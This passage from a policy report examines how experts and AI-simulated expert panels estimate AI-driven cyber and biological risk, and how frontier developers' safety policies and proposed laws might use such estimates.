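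Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached then estimated how these inputs would change if criminals had AI systems that could solve progressively harder test problems. Because experts are scarce, the team also created five simulated experts by instructing the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as specialists with different backgrounds. The human panel covered only the ransomware scenario above, while the simulated panel covered all nine scenarios.

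The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound when analysts multiply the inputs, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's. The table gives some of the simulated panel's estimates for the ransomware scenario, using the AI available in October 2025.

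| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 5 |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 9 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million | 7 |

The human experts were less certain than this, especially about more capable AI.

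Such wide ranges would make Koessler and colleagues' proposal hard to apply. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add at most $50 million a year to the damage in this scenario. A model that raised the chance of success from 6.4 to 9 percent, and changed nothing else, would add about $42 million and pass. One that raised it to 11 percent would add $74 million and fail, so the capability threshold would lie between the two. But the weaker model would also fail if there were 13 criminal groups instead of 10, and the simulated experts' range for that number is 4 to 58.

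The method can also produce odd results, such as AI appearing to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought unreliable AI tools might hinder the attackers, but part of the reduction came from how they set their ranges. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With values of 1, 10 and 100, the average is 23.5. If an estimator keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, and the estimated risk drops by more than half.

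Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels simulated with two other models against human experts and found a similar pattern, with close agreement on probabilities but not on counts. The Claude Opus 4.1 panel predicted a larger effect from the more capable AI systems than the GPT-5.1 panel, whose estimates were closer to the human ones.

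*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biological weapons have no equivalent to the decades of incident records available for cyberattacks, because the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero. Experts therefore have to reason about attacks that have never happened. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell to 0.4 percent if a set of safeguards was also in place.

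It will take many years to find out whether these figures are right. Even at 1.5 percent a year, there is an 86 percent chance that ten years will pass without such an epidemic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on these methods, lists calibration against real outcomes as an unresolved problem. Groups of human experts also disagree with one another, so a simulated panel could match one group perfectly and still be wrong.

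### Lessons from other industries

For developers, the best-supported use of risk estimates is ranking hazards. In the ammonia exercise, all six teams that estimated frequencies eventually ranked the same accident first, although their figures differed more than 600-fold, and the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of small leaks outlasted the dispute over its totals. In Murray and colleagues' models, AI helps attackers most with getting into a network, running code there and causing the final damage, which suggests where defenders should look first. This ranking is less certain than one for a reactor, because engineers can check pump failures against records, while most of the cyber estimates come from a single AI model. It may also change with each new generation of AI models. The October 2025 estimates assumed AI that could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks on large infrastructure,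 but ten months later OpenAI could not rule out that Astra could carry out such attacks alone.

A risk estimate affects decisions more when people have agreed beforehand what it will trigger. The recommendations attached to Kentucky's risk scores affected bail decisions independently of the scores. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC and its auditors were still arguing years later over which limit had applied. AI developers can also set a consequence in advance, as OpenAI did with its Critical level. But they set their own limits, as Lyse did for its gas plant, and can waive or rewrite them.

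Anthropic, for example, originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument may be correct, but it means that a voluntary pause is least dependable when competition is strongest. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares earlier versions of twelve policies, found conditions for halting development in eight of them.

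People who want a particular answer should not produce the estimate. By Williams's account, FDA managers dictated lower cost estimates for a seafood rule they had already chosen. Reactor owners' risk estimates for ten serious violations averaged about an eighth of the NRC's. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the Risk Report and two executives approve it. That separates the roles, but they all work for a company that earns money from releasing models. Anthropic requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. The NRC could challenge an owner's figure with its own models, but Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations yet do comparable work on AI.

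Collecting estimates independently has the best experimental support of these practices, since Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and did worse in only one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's method in full, uses a version of Delphi in which experts discuss their first estimates before revising them. Simulated experts are less independent, because five characters played by one AI model may share its mistakes, just as chemical engineers can share a faulty database. The simulated panel's answers varied less than the human panel's, which could reflect real agreement or a lack of independence.

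Ranges matter most when an estimate is near a limit, as with the hypothetical Dutch plant that passed but had a 44 percent chance of exceeding the limit. A developer that published a range would also need a rule for using it, such as requiring the average or the 95th percentile to stay below the limit. The choice of rule would often decide the outcome, because AI estimates are so uncertain that the best guess can be below the limit while the upper end is several times above it. OpenAI already applies a qualitative version of the stricter rule when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has.

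Developers have been less exact about safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for generally not specifying how much assurance its safeguards must provide. If a company stated that its filters must stop, say, 99 percent of attempts in an outside test, a tester could check whether they did. The company could collect evidence for that figure in weeks, but not for the probability of an epidemic.

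Finally, developers should record their reasons when they make a decision. The NRC explained its Davis-Besse decision a year late, and by then nobody could establish whether the risk estimate had influenced it. OpenAI says it documents why it accepts a risk and what could undermine that reasoning. Anthropic says it will publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Readers could tell whether a risk estimate changed a decision only if these records also included the first estimate, the later revisions and what the company had planned to do before seeing them. Dating the records matters more for AI than for a reactor, because a company may change the model, its safeguards and the tests within a few months. Secrecy also makes such checks harder, although Anthropic promises to show its unredacted reports to at least 200 employees.

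### Whether to require numbers now

Supporters of requiring risk estimates can point out that capability thresholds don't provide them. Murray and colleagues argue that a company that never estimates risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether the reduction is enough. They also think that publishing uncertain numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. The rail collision in the chemical exercise supports this, since reviewers who had accepted the same verbal rating gave numerical estimates that differed by a factor of five million.

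The objections are strongest against a numerical limit that a model must meet before release. A developer could adjust its assumptions until the estimate passed, and outsiders would have no accident record to contradict it. Officials and the public might also think the figure more reliable than it was. And a first guess written into law could be hard to remove, as the NRC's "interim" $1,000 per person-rem was.

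In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December by the news site Transformer, describes three proposals in the US Congress that would set up evaluations of frontier models and let a regulator block dangerous ones. None has become law. As the EU Code shows, rules can require developers to assess risk without requiring them to quantify it, so drafters who want numbers would have to ask for them explicitly.

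The record supports asking for risk estimates but not yet basing release decisions on them. A law could require developers to publish a range for each major hazard and have outsiders make their own estimates. Safeguards would still depend on capability tests with fixed consequences. Developers would have to do extra work to produce estimates that might not change any decisions at first. But regulators could compare the cyber estimates with attacks and ransom payments over the next year or two, and give the estimates more weight if they were accurate. Regulators may never be able to make that comparison for biological weapons, so those decisions would have to be based on capability tests for much longer.
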